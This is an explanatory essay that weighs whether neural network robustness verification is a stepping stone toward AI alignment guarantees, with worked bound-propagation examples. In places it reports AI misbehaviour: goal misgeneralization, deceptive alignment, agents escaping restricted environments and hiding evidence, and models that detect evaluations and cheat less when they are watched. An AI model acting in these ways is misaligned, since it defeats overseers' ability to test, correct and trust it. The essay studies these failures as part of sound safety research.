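# Whether robustness verification research is a stepping stone toward alignment guarantees

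## What a robustness certificate proves and what an alignment guarantee would have to prove

Neural network verification is a branch of computer science that tries to prove mathematically that a trained neural network has a stated property. Since 2017 its researchers have built algorithms, software and an annual competition. They have spent most of their effort on proving that a small change to an input, such as faint noise on a photograph, cannot change the class the network assigns to it. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. Some researchers see today's proofs about small input changes as groundwork for later guarantees about how capable AI systems behave. Others think the two kinds of guarantee have little in common. Which view is right depends on what verification researchers prove and what a proof of alignment would have to contain.

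### Networks, specifications and local robustness

For the purposes of a proof, a neural network is a function f that takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image, and returns another list, often one score per class. The class with the highest score is the network's answer. To compute the scores, the network alternates weighted sums with a simple nonlinear function. In this literature that function is usually ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights stop changing once training ends, so f is then fixed and fully specified. The University of Pennsylvania's lecture slides *Verifying Robustness* (2024) describe a network of this kind as a program without loops. This makes verification easier, because current tools for ordinary programs need the programmer to supply an extra condition for every loop.

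Proving anything about f requires a specification, which consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) calls these the precondition and the postcondition. The task is to show that whenever x meets the precondition, f(x) meets the postcondition. A property of this form is an input-output property, so it doesn't describe the network's internal workings or anything that happens in the world afterwards.

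Local robustness is the input-output property that researchers have studied most. Choose one input x and a distance ε. The network is locally robust at x if

for all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε: class(f(x′)) = class(f(x)).

The distance is often the largest change to any single number in the list. In the Pennsylvania slides, x is a photograph of a car and ε is 8/255, so each pixel may independently shift by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The postcondition is that the answer remains "car".

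Interest in robustness came from the discovery that ordinary networks lack it. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) shows two photographs that differ by at most 0.0078 in each pixel. The same network classifies one as a three-toed sloth and the other as a race car, both with more than 99% confidence. Testing can find such pairs but cannot show that none exist. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) points out that a test covers one input, while a proof covers every input in a region. A certificate is a proof, or a computed bound that amounts to one, that a stated property holds for every input in a stated set.

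A certificate of local robustness covers only the neighbourhood of one input, so a new photograph of the same car needs a new certificate. The formula above also doesn't require the network's answer to be right. A network that answers "cat" to everything is perfectly robust, and one that mistakes a particular stop sign for a speed limit sign may do so robustly. Kwiatkowska and Zhang include the true label in their definition to rule out such cases. To score a whole network, researchers report its certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved robust at a stated distance. If a network gets 900 of 1,000 test images right and a verifier certifies 600 of those, its certified accuracy is 60%. Global robustness constrains the network over its whole input space. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) explains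 that this is harder to handle because it relates several runs of the network to one another, whereas local robustness compares each run with a fixed answer. The paper notes that most existing work targets the local version.

A certificate may also fall short of what its reader wants in two other ways. First, the set of inputs it covers may not match the intended one. A ball of radius ε stands in for a human idea, roughly "the same picture with changes nobody would notice". This is tolerable for images but not for text, because two sentences with the same meaning can be far apart when converted to vectors, and a vector close to a sentence may correspond to no sentence at all. This mismatch between a property stated in human concepts and its translation into a set of vectors that a verifier can handle is called the embedding gap. Second, the network it covers may not match the intended one.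 *TorchLean* (2026), which presents a framework for stating and checking such proofs inside the proof assistant Lean, warns that a certificate computed with the wrong padding convention or attention mask applies to a different computation from the one intended.

### A worked example

Verifiers differ in how they search for a proof, and a network small enough for pencil and paper shows the main ideas. It has two inputs and one output, and its first layer is essentially that of the running example in Kwiatkowska and Zhang:

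h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
y = h2 − h1

Suppose a positive y means class A and anything else means class B. At the point (1, 0.5), the two sums are 0.5 and 1.5, so y = 1 and the answer is A. The claim to prove is that y stays positive when each input moves by up to ε = 0.3, so x1 can range from 0.7 to 1.3 and x2 from 0.2 to 0.8.

Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, limits on the values the network can take over the whole set of inputs. Its simplest form carries an interval for each quantity:

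- x1 − x2 lies between −0.1 and 1.1, so h1 lies between 0 and 1.1.
- x1 + x2 lies between 0.9 and 2.1, and so does h2.
- y = h2 − h1 therefore lies between 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2 and 2.1 − 0 = 2.1.

The lower limit is negative, so the calculation has not proved that y is positive, even though y is positive everywhere in the region. The value −0.2 combines the smallest h2 with the largest h1, but no single input produces both, because h2 = 0.9 needs x1 = 0.7 and h1 = 1.1 needs x1 = 1.3. The intervals don't record that both quantities depend on the same x1.

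Branch and bound fixes this by splitting the problem into cases until the bounds are tight enough to decide each one. Here only h1 needs splitting, because x1 + x2 is always positive and its ReLU changes nothing, so the method splits on the sign of x1 − x2.

If x1 − x2 is zero or more, both ReLUs pass their inputs through, and y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, which is at least 0.4. If x1 − x2 is negative, h1 is zero and y = x1 + x2, which is at least 0.9. These are the only two cases and y is positive in both, so the claim holds. The split alone would not have been enough, because plain interval arithmetic still gives a lower bound of −0.2 on y in the first case. The proof works because fixing the sign makes h1 exactly x1 − x2, a linear formula, so x1 cancels.

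A sound verifier never certifies a false property, and a complete verifier, given enough time, decides every property it is given. Interval bounds are sound but incomplete, which Kohli and colleagues explain as meaning that a property can be true even when the bound is not tight enough to prove it. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes three possible results for such a verifier: a proof, a counterexample, or an inconclusive run. An inconclusive run is not evidence that the network has a flaw.

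How often a method fails in this way depends on how tight its bounds are. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a sharper kind of bound propagation that encloses each uncertain ReLU between two straight lines and keeps x1 and x2 in the formulas as symbols. Applied to the example at ε = 0.3, their upper line for h1 is (11/12)(x1 − x2) + 11/120, and the resulting lower limit on y is 0.35. That proves the claim with no split at all, though it falls a little short of the true minimum, 0.4. The differences show when ε grows:

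| Method | Lower limit on y | Proves y positive for |
|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 1 − 4ε | ε below 0.25 |
| Straight-line bounds | 1.25 − 3ε (once ε exceeds 0.25) | ε below about 0.417 |
| Splitting on x1 − x2 | 1 − 2ε | ε below 0.5 |

At ε = 0.5 the property fails because x2 can reach zero, which makes y zero too. For ε between 0.417 and 0.5, the network is robust, but only the method that splits can prove it.

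Splitting one uncertain ReLU gives two cases, but every further split can double the number, so 30 uncertain ReLUs could give more than a billion. Verifiers avoid most of these cases by splitting only where the bounds fail. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. The verifier computes a bound for the current case and closes the case if the bound is positive. Otherwise, it picks one ReLU and adds two cases to the queue, one where the ReLU's input is negative and one where it is not. The proof is complete when the queue is empty. Ren, Zhang and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier that works this way, on five networks trained on small images, and the search trees had sizes from 163 to 2,535. That is far from the worst case, but each node requires another pass of bound propagation through the network, and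 the whole tree answers a question about one image. Better search helps somewhat. Their own method skips nodes predicted to be irrelevant, which cuts average verification time by 17% to 30%.

No known trick removes the worst case. For the most common network types and properties, complete verification is NP-complete, as *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports, with a worst-case cost that depends on the number of nonlinear units. In practical terms this means that nobody knows an algorithm that is fast on every instance. (Reluplex, the 2017 verifier from which much of the field descends, also splits on ReLUs, and only when it has to.)

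Another way to get more proofs is to change the network instead of the verifier. Certified training trains a network so that its properties are easier to prove. Kohli and colleagues explain that if the bound is differentiable and quick to compute, training can adjust the weights to improve the bound as well as accuracy on the data. Their group did this with plain intervals, the crudest method in the table, which had been expected to be too loose to be useful. They lowered the provable error rate on two standard image collections below the best earlier results.

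### What an alignment guarantee would have to cover

An alignment guarantee would be an assurance, by proof or by a justified bound on probability, that an AI system will not act against its overseers' intentions in ways that matter. No such guarantee exists for the most capable current systems. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a statement by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, says that with present models and methods, formal techniques cannot give strong assurance about how frontier systems will behave. It also reports that most alignment research in practice defines alignment behaviourally, as ensuring that AI behaves as intended, because scientists do not know what coherent goals such systems have, if any. Guaranteeing even this modest form of alignment would require proving more than local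 robustness.

The most obvious difference is the set of situations each must cover. A robustness certificate covers a region specified in advance around a known input, while an alignment guarantee would have to cover everything the system may meet in use. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) observes that formal verification needs a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and that with AI the environment model may be the part that fails. For a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables. One can instead use a very permissive model in which the other drivers may do almost anything, but then the verifier reports so many unrealistic accidents that its output is useless.

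Testing has a related weakness that proof can avoid. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) points out that evaluations assume test inputs resemble deployment inputs. This assumption fails over long periods, and it fails badly if a system can detect features found only in tests and behave well when they are present, which the paper calls deceptive alignment. A proof over all inputs in a set holds whether or not the system can tell a test from real use, provided the set contains both kinds of input. The difficulty is then in describing that set.

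An alignment guarantee would also have to cover the effects of a system's outputs. The postcondition "the score for car is the highest" refers only to numbers the network produces. But the same command to delete a directory may be routine housekeeping or a disaster, depending on what the directory holds. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that verifying outcomes requires a world model, meaning a mathematical description of the system's surroundings that makes it possible to state and prove claims about the effects of its outputs. Without one, they say, we can verify only how outputs relate to inputs. Their example is a chatbot that should never offer harmful advice. Whether a piece of advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

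The effects of an output may depend on facts that nobody knows yet. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) gives the example of an AI system that helps a drug company optimise a protein interaction. The help looks harmless until a new pathogen appears that relies on a closely related interaction, and an attacker could then use the same knowledge. Großmann concludes that if people infer misalignment from bad results after the fact, almost any harm can count as "unintended" and the word no longer names a testable property. So the target has to be defined beforehand, as in negligence law, which judges an action by what was knowable at the time. On that reading, a guarantee would concern effects that a reasonable model could predict, which are still much harder to specify than a ball of radius ε.

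What a system must achieve can be easier to specify than the perception it needs to achieve it. Seshia and colleagues note that it is easy to specify that a car must keep a minimum distance from any object, even though nobody can write a specification for the part of the car that recognises pedestrians.

The remaining requirement comes from how AI systems acquire their behaviour. Engineers reward or correct a network's outputs, rather than programming its aims directly, and hope that the right behaviour carries over. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a well-known video game case in which the training procedure rewarded an agent if and only if it collected a coin, exactly as intended. During training, going to the end of the level also earned the reward, and the agent learned to do that instead of looking for the coin. When reaching the end no longer meant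 collecting the coin, the agent still competently went to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which contains the first experimental demonstrations of this kind of failure, infers that optimising a system for an objective does not ensure that the system learns to pursue that objective.

According to *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the failure occurs when a model in a new setting still has the capabilities needed for the intended goal, but its behaviour fits some other goal instead. This definition does not require the model to have desires or an inner representation of a goal. AI systems have also acted against users' intentions outside games. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root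 cause investigations*, it documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against what their users wanted, some of which involved escapes from restricted environments and attempts to hide the evidence. The count does not show what in each agent's training was responsible.

It is unclear how much unintended aims hinder verification. A verifier examines the trained network, not the reward used to train it, so a wrong aim would show up as a violated property if the specification covered the situations where that aim affects behaviour. The coin-collecting agent would pass any check restricted to levels like those it was trained on, but fail one that included levels with the coin elsewhere. Moving the coin is an obvious test in that game, but nobody has a list of the situations in which a general-purpose system's learned behaviour differs from what was intended. Such a system may also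 have learned to act differently when observed. For these reasons, some researchers think a guarantee would need to cover the inside of the network, which an input-output property by definition does not.

A single counterexample in the ball refutes a robustness certificate. In this respect, an alignment guarantee could be easier to achieve, because it could be a bound on probability. Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow such bounds, along with estimates that become more accurate as the computation runs longer. Casper and colleagues compare such quantitative bounds to the standards that already apply to jet engines and nuclear reactors.

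### Three claims behind "stepping stone"

People who call robustness verification a stepping stone toward alignment guarantees may mean any of at least three claims, each of which can be true or false independently of the others.

It can mean that the methods transfer. Bound propagation and branch and bound don't require the inputs to be photographs. The calculation above would have been the same if x1 and x2 had been the speed and heading of an aircraft, and early verifiers worked on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. If somebody writes down a property that matters for alignment, and it concerns a function built from sums and simple nonlinearities, these algorithms are candidates for proving it. Successful use of the algorithms on problems unlike those they were built for would be evidence for this claim.

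"Stepping stone" can also mean that the tools and standards transfer: file formats for specifications, shared benchmarks, independent checking of proofs, and the habit of stating exactly what a certificate covers. In 2019, Kohli and colleagues asked for publicly available verification tools and some standardisation of the algorithms behind them. Researchers have held the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition since 2020. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, credits the combination of a common specification format and an annual competition with making certified robustness a reproducible engineering claim. Practices like these could outlast every algorithm now in the competition and help people verify things other than neural networks.

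In its most ambitious sense, "stepping stone" means that researchers can extend the properties they verify into the ones alignment needs. On this view, small pixel changes were a convenient place to start, and researchers can move step by step to richer specifications until they reach claims about behaviour. Kohli and colleagues also expressed this hope. They called small image perturbations an excellent testbed, reported early work on other specifications, such as consistency with physical laws, and looked forward to systems that start from partial human specifications and learn the rest from feedback.

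Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for another. A verifier that handles a network ten times larger on the same image benchmark improves the methods but proves the same kind of property. A project that used branch-and-bound code from robustness verification to prove facts about a world model would be evidence that the methods transfer, even if no robustness property ever developed into a behavioural one. And a critic can believe that no extension of local robustness will ever produce alignment and still use the field's software.

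## The case that robustness verification is a stepping stone

The case starts from a limit of testing that Goodfellow and Papernot described in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* in 2017. At the time, image classifiers were easy to fool and no defence worked completely. Finding n inputs that make a system fail shows that at least n such inputs exist. A defender needs to know that at most n exist, and more tests can't establish that, because an attacker can send an input that nobody tried. Goodfellow and Papernot concluded that security requires verification, by which they meant a compelling argument that the system will not misbehave across a very broad range of circumstances.

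The problem was practical as well as logical. A model that withstands the fast gradient sign method, a quick way to compute a misleading image, may still fail against a slower, more thorough attack. In 2019, Kohli and colleagues reported that many models that looked robust against weak attacks had essentially 0% accuracy against stronger ones, so their good scores had mostly reflected the weakness of the attacks.

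Random testing can give a statistical upper bound on the failure rate. If 10,000 randomly drawn inputs produce no failure, then with 95% confidence the true failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, since a system with a higher rate would have less than a 5% chance of passing every test. But this assumes that later inputs come from the same source as the test inputs, which isn't true when an attacker chooses them or somebody puts the system to a new use. Goodfellow and Papernot add that the formal guarantees of statistical learning theory are often so conservative that engineers don't use them.

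Goodfellow and Papernot didn't think the verifiers of 2017 had solved the problem. Those tools proved that a network's answer stays constant near one input, but nobody can list all the inputs around which it should stay constant. The small ball around each input was also somewhat arbitrary. Researchers chose it because people agree that everything inside has the same class, but the true region is presumably larger and less regular. Goodfellow and Papernot wanted verification to cover every input that a model ought to classify correctly. They left open whether this is possible, since a model that is both accurate and fully robust may not exist.

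### DeepMind's 2019 programme

Kohli, Dvijotham, Uesato and Gowal, of DeepMind's Robust and Verified Deep Learning group, based their programme on a broad definition of a bug as any behaviour inconsistent with a system's specification. On this definition, a misread photograph and a catastrophic action by a robot are both bugs. The properties they listed to check included robustness to small perturbations, safety constraints and the laws of physics. For each property, they wanted to search for violations, train networks to avoid them and finally prove that none remain.

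Alignment failures can happen without an attacker, so it isn't obvious that methods from security should help with them. Kohli addressed this in a podcast interview, *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), where he said that either nature or an adversary will find a bug, and that both are harmful. A failure that happens once in a million uses will happen about ten times a day in a system used ten million times a day.

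In the same interview, Kohli described a progression of specifications. It is trivial to check that a network agrees with its training examples, and harder to check that its answer stays the same, or changes in a particular way, when the input changes. The progression continues to richer questions that people may want to ask later. The table lists examples from the programme in this order, with one simple way of writing each.

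| Specification | What must hold | What it requires beyond the network f |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | f(x) = y for each example (x, y) | A list of correct answers |
| Local robustness | class(f(x′)) = class(f(x)) for all x′ within ε of x | A distance |
| Meaningful changes | class(f(g(x, z))) = class(f(x)) for all z in a range | A generator g that alters, say, the lighting in a picture |
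| Physical law | energy(f(x)) ≤ energy(x) for all x in a set | A known law, here for a network predicting the next state of a pendulum with friction |
| Learned specification | s(x, f(x)) ≥ 0 for all x in a set | A scoring function s trained on human feedback |

The progression in the table is technically plausible because researchers would not need a new kind of proof for each row. If the generator g is a neural network, then applying g and then f is just a larger network. Adding a learned scoring function s also gives a larger network. Bound propagation and branch and bound work on the combined network as they do on f alone, although the bounds may be looser.

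In a talk, Chongli Qin, another member of the group, described work on meaningful changes. A classifier that decides whether a person is smiling, for instance, should give the same answer whatever the person's skin tone. In her example, a generative model produced the changes, and the classifier was then trained on the worst ones. This reduced the gap in accuracy between two groups from 33% to 3.8%. The result shows that researchers could replace the ball of radius ε with a set of changes that people care about and get useful results. It is not a certificate, because it came from training and testing.

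A specification learned from feedback is harder to trust. Suppose the scoring function sometimes gives high marks to advice that is pleasant but harmful. A verifier could then correctly prove that a chatbot's advice always scores well, and the chatbot could still do harm. People would need some reason beyond the proof to believe that the scoring function captures what they want.

Kohli and colleagues also expected hand-designed methods to struggle as AI systems became more complex, so they proposed using AI to help evaluate and verify AI, which would let the methods improve along with the systems. They had already done something similar in testing, where one of their techniques trained a second function to predict which situations would make an agent fail and then concentrated the search on those situations. This technique and a related search method could find in minutes failures that random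 testing would have taken days to find or missed entirely.

Kohli thought all this was relevant to much more capable systems. DeepMind also had a team working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could in principle solve any problem people can. In the Wiblin and Harris interview, he called it a sister team that shared techniques with his own, and said that value alignment and consistency with a specification are at a basic level "quite similar" problems. He saw one challenge specific to AGI. Engineers can use a limited language to specify what a narrow system should do, but it's unclear what language would be adequate for a system that can do anything.

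Qin was more reserved. She could write formulas for near-term problems and train networks to satisfy them, but she said "my imagination fails me" about the long term. She considered the long term equally important but claimed less professional insight into it. The two accounts show that at least some of the people building these methods saw a continuous path to alignment, but they are much weaker evidence that the path exists.

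Kohli's reply to the worry that verification is too hard is more substantial. No algorithm can decide for every computer program whether it will eventually stop, but engineers have good tools for proving that many of the programs they write will stop. Neural network verification could likewise succeed in practice despite the worst-case results. Kohli also pointed out that networks have simpler building blocks than ordinary programs, which combine many types of operation.

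This comparison works well for the difficulty of computing a proof, but less well for the difficulty of specifying what to prove, because "the program stops" is a short and complete specification. Kohli himself thought that specifying what people want was the more critical problem.

### The Verified AI agenda

Seshia and colleagues, whose "Verified AI" agenda first appeared in 2016, begin with the whole system instead of the network. They come from formal methods, the field that proves properties of hardware and software. Engineers routinely use its tools to design integrated circuits, and Seshia and colleagues attribute this success to advances in "computational engines". One example is a SAT solver, a program that determines whether any combination of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, whatever the formula describes. They call for engines suited to AI, and on the stepping-stone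 view, robustness verifiers are early examples.

The agenda lists five challenges: modelling the environment, writing specifications, modelling systems that learn, building the engines, and designing systems to be correct from the start. Its proposals for the first two explain how a proof about a network could contribute to a guarantee about what happens in the world.

The agenda gives the example of a car that must keep a minimum distance from other objects, say 5 metres. If the car travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared, it needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If its software takes half a second to react, the car covers another 10 metres first. Its detector must therefore report a stationary obstacle by the time it is 25 + 10 + 5 = 40 metres away. The requirement on the car thus implies an input-output property that the neural network must satisfy.

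The calculation also relies on an assumption about the road, since a car on ice can't brake that hard. Seshia and colleagues want designers to identify assumptions of this kind and have the system check them while it runs. The car is then guaranteed to keep its distance only while the assumptions hold. When one fails, the car can at least warn the driver.

Engineers must still prove that the detector meets the 40-metre requirement. This is difficult because the requirement applies to every image of an obstacle at that distance, and nobody can define that set exactly. Local robustness certificates cover small parts of the set, around images that engineers already have. Seshia and colleagues suggest in their agenda that the network may not need an exact specification, and that a "likely specification", inferred from examples of behaviour, could be enough. That is reasonable if the specification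 guides testing, which is the use they mainly intend. But if a proof about the whole car depends on it, any mistake in the specification becomes a gap in the proof.

They also suggest quantitative specifications, which would bring verification closer to machine learning. Formal specifications are traditionally either true or false, while engineers train networks by minimising a loss. A quantitative specification would measure by how much the system satisfies a requirement, for example that the car stopped with 3 metres to spare. Engineers could both train on that number and try to prove that it never falls below zero. Certified training already does this for robustness, using the lower bound on the correct class's lead.

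The agenda gives robustness verification a more modest role than the DeepMind programme does. Robustness need not develop into alignment, because the important property belongs to the whole system and the proof about the network is only one part of a larger argument. The agenda is therefore good support for the claim that methods transfer, but it supports the claim about properties only where someone can state the system-level requirement. That is much easier for a car's following distance than for most of what people want from a general-purpose assistant.

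### Davidad's argument from universal quantification

David Dalrymple, known online as davidad and the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, connects robustness verification to alignment more directly. He offers the following argument as a response to goal misgeneralisation, the kind of failure seen in the coin-collecting agent.

1. Let S be all the situations a system may meet, and T the smaller set in which people have tested it. Tests show at most that a property P, such as pursuing the intended goal, holds throughout T.
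2. P may still fail in S outside T. The coin agent passed every test while the coin was always at the end of the level.
3. Only an argument for a universally quantified statement, "for all s in S, P(s)", can rule out such failures.
4. People can make arguments of this form about trained neural networks, as the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition demonstrates.
5. Researchers therefore have reason to look for arguments of this form about alignment.

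The first three steps are almost purely logical, and they show why more testing of the same kind would not solve the problem. The fourth is also correct, because certificates of local robustness have this form and verifiers produce them for networks whose inner workings nobody understands. Anyone who thinks trained networks are too opaque for universal proofs has to explain why these proofs succeed.

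People can reasonably disagree about the last step. In a typical robustness problem, S is a ball of possible inputs and P is a comparison between output scores. For alignment, S would contain situations in the world and P would refer to intentions or harm. The competition therefore shows that arguments of this form are possible, but not that anyone can define the S and P that alignment requires.

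Dalrymple accepts part of this. He thinks nobody will know enough about the world to prove that an unlucky coincidence won't cause a catastrophe, so he aims for guaranteed bounds on the probability of catastrophe, calculated within a world model. A critic objected that such a model would have too many states and actions to check, so the verifier would have to leave some out or lose precision by grouping them.

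Dalrymple replied that a bound can be coarse and still be sound. One technique he points to divides infinitely many states into a finite number of cells and gives each move between cells a range of probabilities. Using the worst value in every range can make the system look more dangerous than it is, but never safer. Interval bounds on a network behave the same way. If the bound is too loose to justify confidence, people don't deploy the system, so the result is a wasted project rather than a disaster. This addresses the worry about false assurance, but every system worth having might still fail the check.

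He doesn't expect existing techniques to scale well, and hopes powerful AI will help search for certificates, much as the DeepMind group did. That hope looks less speculative than it did in 2019. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that its models formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, turning it into a form a computer can check. A sound checker accepts only valid proofs, so people could use a certificate found by an AI system without trusting the system that found it. AI-run tests lack this protection, because a weak or uncooperative tester can miss failures.

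Still, mathematicians already had a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and its statement fits on one line. A true claim about a large network may have no short proof. Even with better proof search, researchers would also have to decide which claim to prove, and Dalrymple himself regards modelling the world as the hard part.

### Whether tests can still be trusted

Evidence from 2026 strengthens the premise that testing is not enough, because some AI systems can now recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's November system card linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema objects that the card gives little indication of how the behaviour changed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes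 a small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic says is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2. Fable cheated in 34% of runs of a task designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt said that the task was part of a benchmark. peralice calls the work very tentative. *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026) reports OpenAI's statement that its newer models can often tell when someone is testing them. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of their training or because they noticed the evaluation. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AISI, 2026) states that developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended.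 These findings support the need for guarantees, but they do not show that robustness research will supply them.

Recent statements from people who work on verification are more cautious than Kohli's or Dalrymple's. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) argues that although nobody wrote a network by hand, it follows a precise sequence of instructions, so it can in principle be formally verified. The notes consider applications in autonomous cars and medical diagnosis, and they stress that methods must scale to networks with millions of parameters. The largest language models have many thousands of times more.

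The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) distinguishes worst-case guarantees, which formal verification can provide, from probabilistic ones, which are more feasible for complex systems. Probabilistic guarantees may miss rare events and are hard to combine with reasoning about a larger system that also contains ordinary software. This is a problem for the stepping-stone view, because most robustness certificates are worst-case guarantees, while an alignment guarantee for a complex system would probably have to be probabilistic. Rare events are also among the things an alignment guarantee would most need to cover. The report also recommends monitoring systems against formal safety properties while they run, which is close to what Seshia and colleagues propose for the car.

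### What researchers should find if the view is right

If the methods transfer, verification algorithms built for robustness should be used in other proofs, such as those about controllers for physical systems, learned models of a system's surroundings, or components of language models. The best evidence would be people outside the field using an existing verifier to prove something they could not otherwise have proved. A paper that only cites the robustness literature is weak evidence. If the stepping-stone view is wrong, people who need proofs about behaviour will try these verifiers, find them unsuitable, and build something else.

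If the tools and standards transfer, we would expect people with no interest in small pixel changes to adopt them, and developers and auditors to start stating exactly what their certificates cover. Those statements would probably come later than the reuse of algorithms, since there is little reason to standardise claims that nobody can make yet.

The most demanding prediction follows from the claim about properties. Over time, researchers should verify richer specifications, moving down the table from balls of radius ε to meaningful changes and learned specifications, and then beyond it to sequences of actions and their effects. If they can prove each richer property only for much smaller networks, they may never be able to prove rich properties of large ones.

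The hope that AI will help verify AI can also be tested. If it is right, researchers should have progressed faster toward proving harder properties as AI systems got better at mathematics, and some of the new certificates should be ones that existing verifiers had tried and failed to find.

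## The case that input-output verification is a dead end for alignment

A person can accept every certificate that robustness researchers have produced and still doubt that this work leads to alignment. Critics argue that nobody can write down the property alignment needs, that harm happens in the world rather than in a network's outputs, and that certificates cover only small neighbourhoods of existing inputs. Solving one of these problems would leave the other two in place. However, much of the criticism is aimed at proposals to prove that AI systems will do no harm in the world, and a critic of those proposals may not object to robustness research.

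### Nobody can write the specification

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has proposed verification as one of several ways to stop an AI system from failing badly in rare situations. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that the specification problem looked like a "deal-breaker" unless researchers combined verification with other methods, because people can't write down a good specification of what they want. Christiano had also suggested using verification to carry guarantees over from one model to another, which Shah thought could work in theory but would be very resource-intensive, since most verification techniques assume fast, unlimited access to the specification. Shah later agreed that the resources required weren't a clear obstruction, because satisfying an easy property might add little to the resources needed to train for a hard task, but this didn't resolve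 the problem of writing specifications.

Kohli is far more optimistic but shares the premise. In the Wiblin and Harris interview, he said, "You can only verify what you can specify," and described training examples as a partial specification that never completely captures the task. He compared the problem to explaining what a car is. If the speaker says that a car has four wheels and moves, a child's four-wheeled scooter also fits, so the speaker has to add that a car is bigger and that people sit inside. People can repair a definition this way because they already share most of the concepts, but it's unclear how far a machine shares them.

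A specification can also be precise but incomplete. Suppose an engineer asks a program-writing tool for a function that sorts a list, and specifies that each number in the output must be smaller than the next. A function that always returns an empty list satisfies this, as does one that ignores its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on. A verifier would correctly certify both. The missing condition, that the output must contain the same numbers as the input, is easy to add once somebody notices it, but nobody knows how many conditions are missing for a general-purpose assistant.

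A 2021 essay on careers in formal verification describes three possible futures. Safety may be formally specifiable, meaning people will eventually write a definition of safe AI that a computer can check. It may be informally specifiable, meaning they will define it in mathematics or philosophy but never in a form that tools can use. Or it may be nonspecifiable, meaning nobody will ever write a definition. Verification tools help only in the first case. The essay's author thought it between two-thirds and three-quarters likely that expertise in building such tools is not a route to reducing existential risk from AI. In a newsletter summary of the essay, Shah wrote that nobody seems to expect formally specifiable safety in practice, not even a research centre whose mission is to build provably beneficial AI.

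Nora Ammann, who co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has a good reply in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. A safety specification can mark out the states that a system must never enter without describing everything people value, which is easier and errs on the side of caution. The career essay similarly argues that a bank can prove that its password check leaks nothing without verifying the rest of its website.

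Ammann adds that most approaches to AI safety face the same gap between what people intend and what they specify, and that a formal specification can at least be inspected. This is only partly right, because the gap is a bigger problem for verification than for testing. A tester can recognise a particular answer as harmful without a definition of harm, but a verifier needs a rule that determines in advance whether any possible answer is harmful.

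Until someone has the definition, the objection rules out proving that a general-purpose system is fully aligned. It still allows proofs that a system won't cause particular disasters, and each of those proofs is useful on its own. Nobody knows how much of the total risk comes from disasters that people can specify. Greg Anderson, a researcher quoted in the career essay, also describes overconfidence as a classic problem in formal verification, because people trust a proved system too much when the specification leaves out some of the bad things that can happen.

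### The harm is outside the network

Dalrymple and colleagues would add a world model so that proofs can cover consequences. Andrew Dickson and Zac Hatfield-Dodds both object that such proofs are only as good as the world model.

Dickson's 2024 essay uses the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory formally verified that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. Their verification did not cover the landing itself, or a short circuit in the computer running the software. Dickson cites figures that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about 20% of the risk. By those figures, perfect software would lower the chance of failure from about 50% to about 40%.

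Dickson's harder example is a machine that makes DNA to order and comes with a proof that its products can't hurt anyone. He argues that such a proof would need a physical simulation of a virus inside a human body over several years. The most advanced cell simulation of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need measurements of the body's starting state. When Google scientists mapped about a millionth of a human brain, they produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so a whole brain would need about 1.4 million petabytes.

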